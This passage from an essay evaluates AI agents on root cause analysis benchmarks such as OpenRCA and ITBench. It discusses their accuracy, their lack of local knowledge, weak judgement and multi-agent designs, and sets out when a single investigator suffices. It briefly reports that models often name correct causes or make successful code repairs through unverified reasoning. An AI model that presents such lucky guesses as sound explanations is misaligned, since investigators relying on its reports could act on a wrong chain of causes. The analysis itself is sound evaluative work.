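| OpenRCA, August 2026 | OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 | 44.9% |
| OpenRCA, September 2026 | EviRCA, with two different models | 40.6% and 43.9% |
| OpenRCA 2.0, June 2026 | Average of 11 models, all causes correct | 20.7% |
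| ITBench-AA, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% |
| ITBench-AA, latest | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% |

Scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable, but the best score on OpenRCA rose roughly fourfold in a year and a half. RCA-Agent did far better with GPT-5.5 than with the model Microsoft used, so better models seem to account for much of the gain.

These systems still fail on about half the cases, often because they lack local knowledge. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, an agent blamed a problem on a jump in one machine's network error count. That count was always erratic under heavy load, and the real cause was an overloaded processor elsewhere, whose readings had changed less. The researchers compare the agent to a capable engineer who has just joined the team. When they gave agents a store of knowledge from earlier diagnoses, average accuracy rose from 36.1% to 59.0%.

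Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tested this kind of knowledge separately from general method by giving a model the same evidence each time and changing only its instructions. Rules drawn from past failures in one installation of a shopping system raised the score on another installation from 14.1% to 35.9%. The model solved fewer cases with a fixed five-step procedure than without it, though those differences could be due to chance. Writing the rules required knowing the correct answers to the past failures, so such rules are of little use for a new kind of fault.

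*Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (2026) supports the same conclusion. When the true cause was among the candidates, a short document describing the system helped a model beat the best alternative method by 7 to 18 percentage points. These results fit Woods' argument, since the knowledge the models lack is often something an experienced colleague could provide. But the results also suggest that once people have written that knowledge down, one investigator with an AI assistant can use it without the colleague.

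Another weakness is judgement. Wang and colleagues found that their system's main difficulty was interpreting evidence it already had. Longer searches don't reliably help. In the first results from Artificial Analysis and IBM, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps per incident and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps and scored 30%. Models that kept investigating tended to add symptoms to their list of causes.

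Models can also reach a right answer for a bad reason. Fang and colleagues found that models named at least one correct component in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified chain of causes in only 61.5%. So in about a fifth of the cases where a model named a correct component, it lacked a sound explanation. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a similar finding for coding agents, in which up to 23.2% of a model's successful repairs came from a chaotic or unverified process. A lucky guess is enough if the only aim is to restore the service, but an investigator who must recommend changes needs the chain of causes, because those changes may target any link in it.

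Running several copies of a model as a team doesn't solve the problem. In Huang and colleagues' tests, mABC, a system that divides the work among agents with different roles, averaged 5.6%, compared with 36.1% for a single general-purpose agent. The comparison is a little unfair, because mABC wasn't designed to report when a fault began, which many OpenRCA questions ask for. But copies of one model, like engineers with identical training, add little knowledge unless each has access to different evidence.

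Real investigations are also harder than these tests. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* notes that existing benchmarks supply the time of the fault and a prepared set of data. Anthropic's engineers had neither in 2025, and much of their difficulty was in realising that several faults overlapped. On OpenRCA, a model also chooses the reason for a failure from a list of five to 15 possibilities, depending on the system. Such a list would not have included the causes of some real failures, such as a reward for a nerdy personality or a manager's decision to put one operator in each car.

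AI assistants are already good substitutes for people whose main task is to read, as in the METR and Redwood inquiry, although somebody has to check their interpretations. An assistant can't supply a fact that nobody recorded, persuade a frightened employee to talk or compel a company to hand over its logs. For now, one person with AI assistants can probably match a small team when all the evidence is on file and explanations are easy to check. On harder faults, an assistant that is wrong about half the time on prepared cases is a weak replacement for colleagues who know the system. If assistants keep improving at their recent rate, that judgement could be out of date within a year or two.

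### When one investigator is enough

Huang and colleagues describe two incidents at a large cloud provider that show how the answer can change within a week. On 15 June, an engineer investigating a slow service saw the number of active database sessions drop from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that repairing the database hadn't solved the problem. Further investigation showed that another part of the service had overloaded its processor and that the drop in sessions was incidental.

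The engineer wrote down how the overload had spread and added a warning that session counts were unreliable. On 21 June, a different service developed a similar fault. The same engineer checked the processor first and solved the problem alone.

Familiar faults like this are common. Huang and colleagues cite research in which 36.2% of incidents with a written troubleshooting guide occurred at least twice. For such a fault, the team's knowledge is already in the guide, and gathering the team again would mostly waste its time. A new fault may also need only one investigator if most of these conditions hold:

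- the evidence is in records that one person can obtain and understand;
- the investigator can test an explanation quickly and safely, for instance by undoing a change;
- the harm has stopped, or somebody else has the authority to stop it;
- the investigator had no part in the decisions under examination, and nobody has a strong reason to hide what happened.

The length limit in Claude Code's system prompt meets these conditions fairly well, since one engineer could have removed it and measured the effect. The goblin habit meets all but the second, because confirming the cause would have required training another model. The Tempe crash and the attack on Hugging Face fail several of them, because several organisations held parts of the evidence and some of their decisions were in question.

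Investigators often can't tell at the start which kind of fault they have. A company can begin with one person and decide in advance when to add others, for example if that person hasn't reproduced the fault within a day or if the evidence points to a manager's decision. An engineer looking into the accounting firm's deleted files could test every hypothesis alone on a copy of the folder. But if that engineer had written the instruction not to ask for confirmation, somebody else should lead the investigation.
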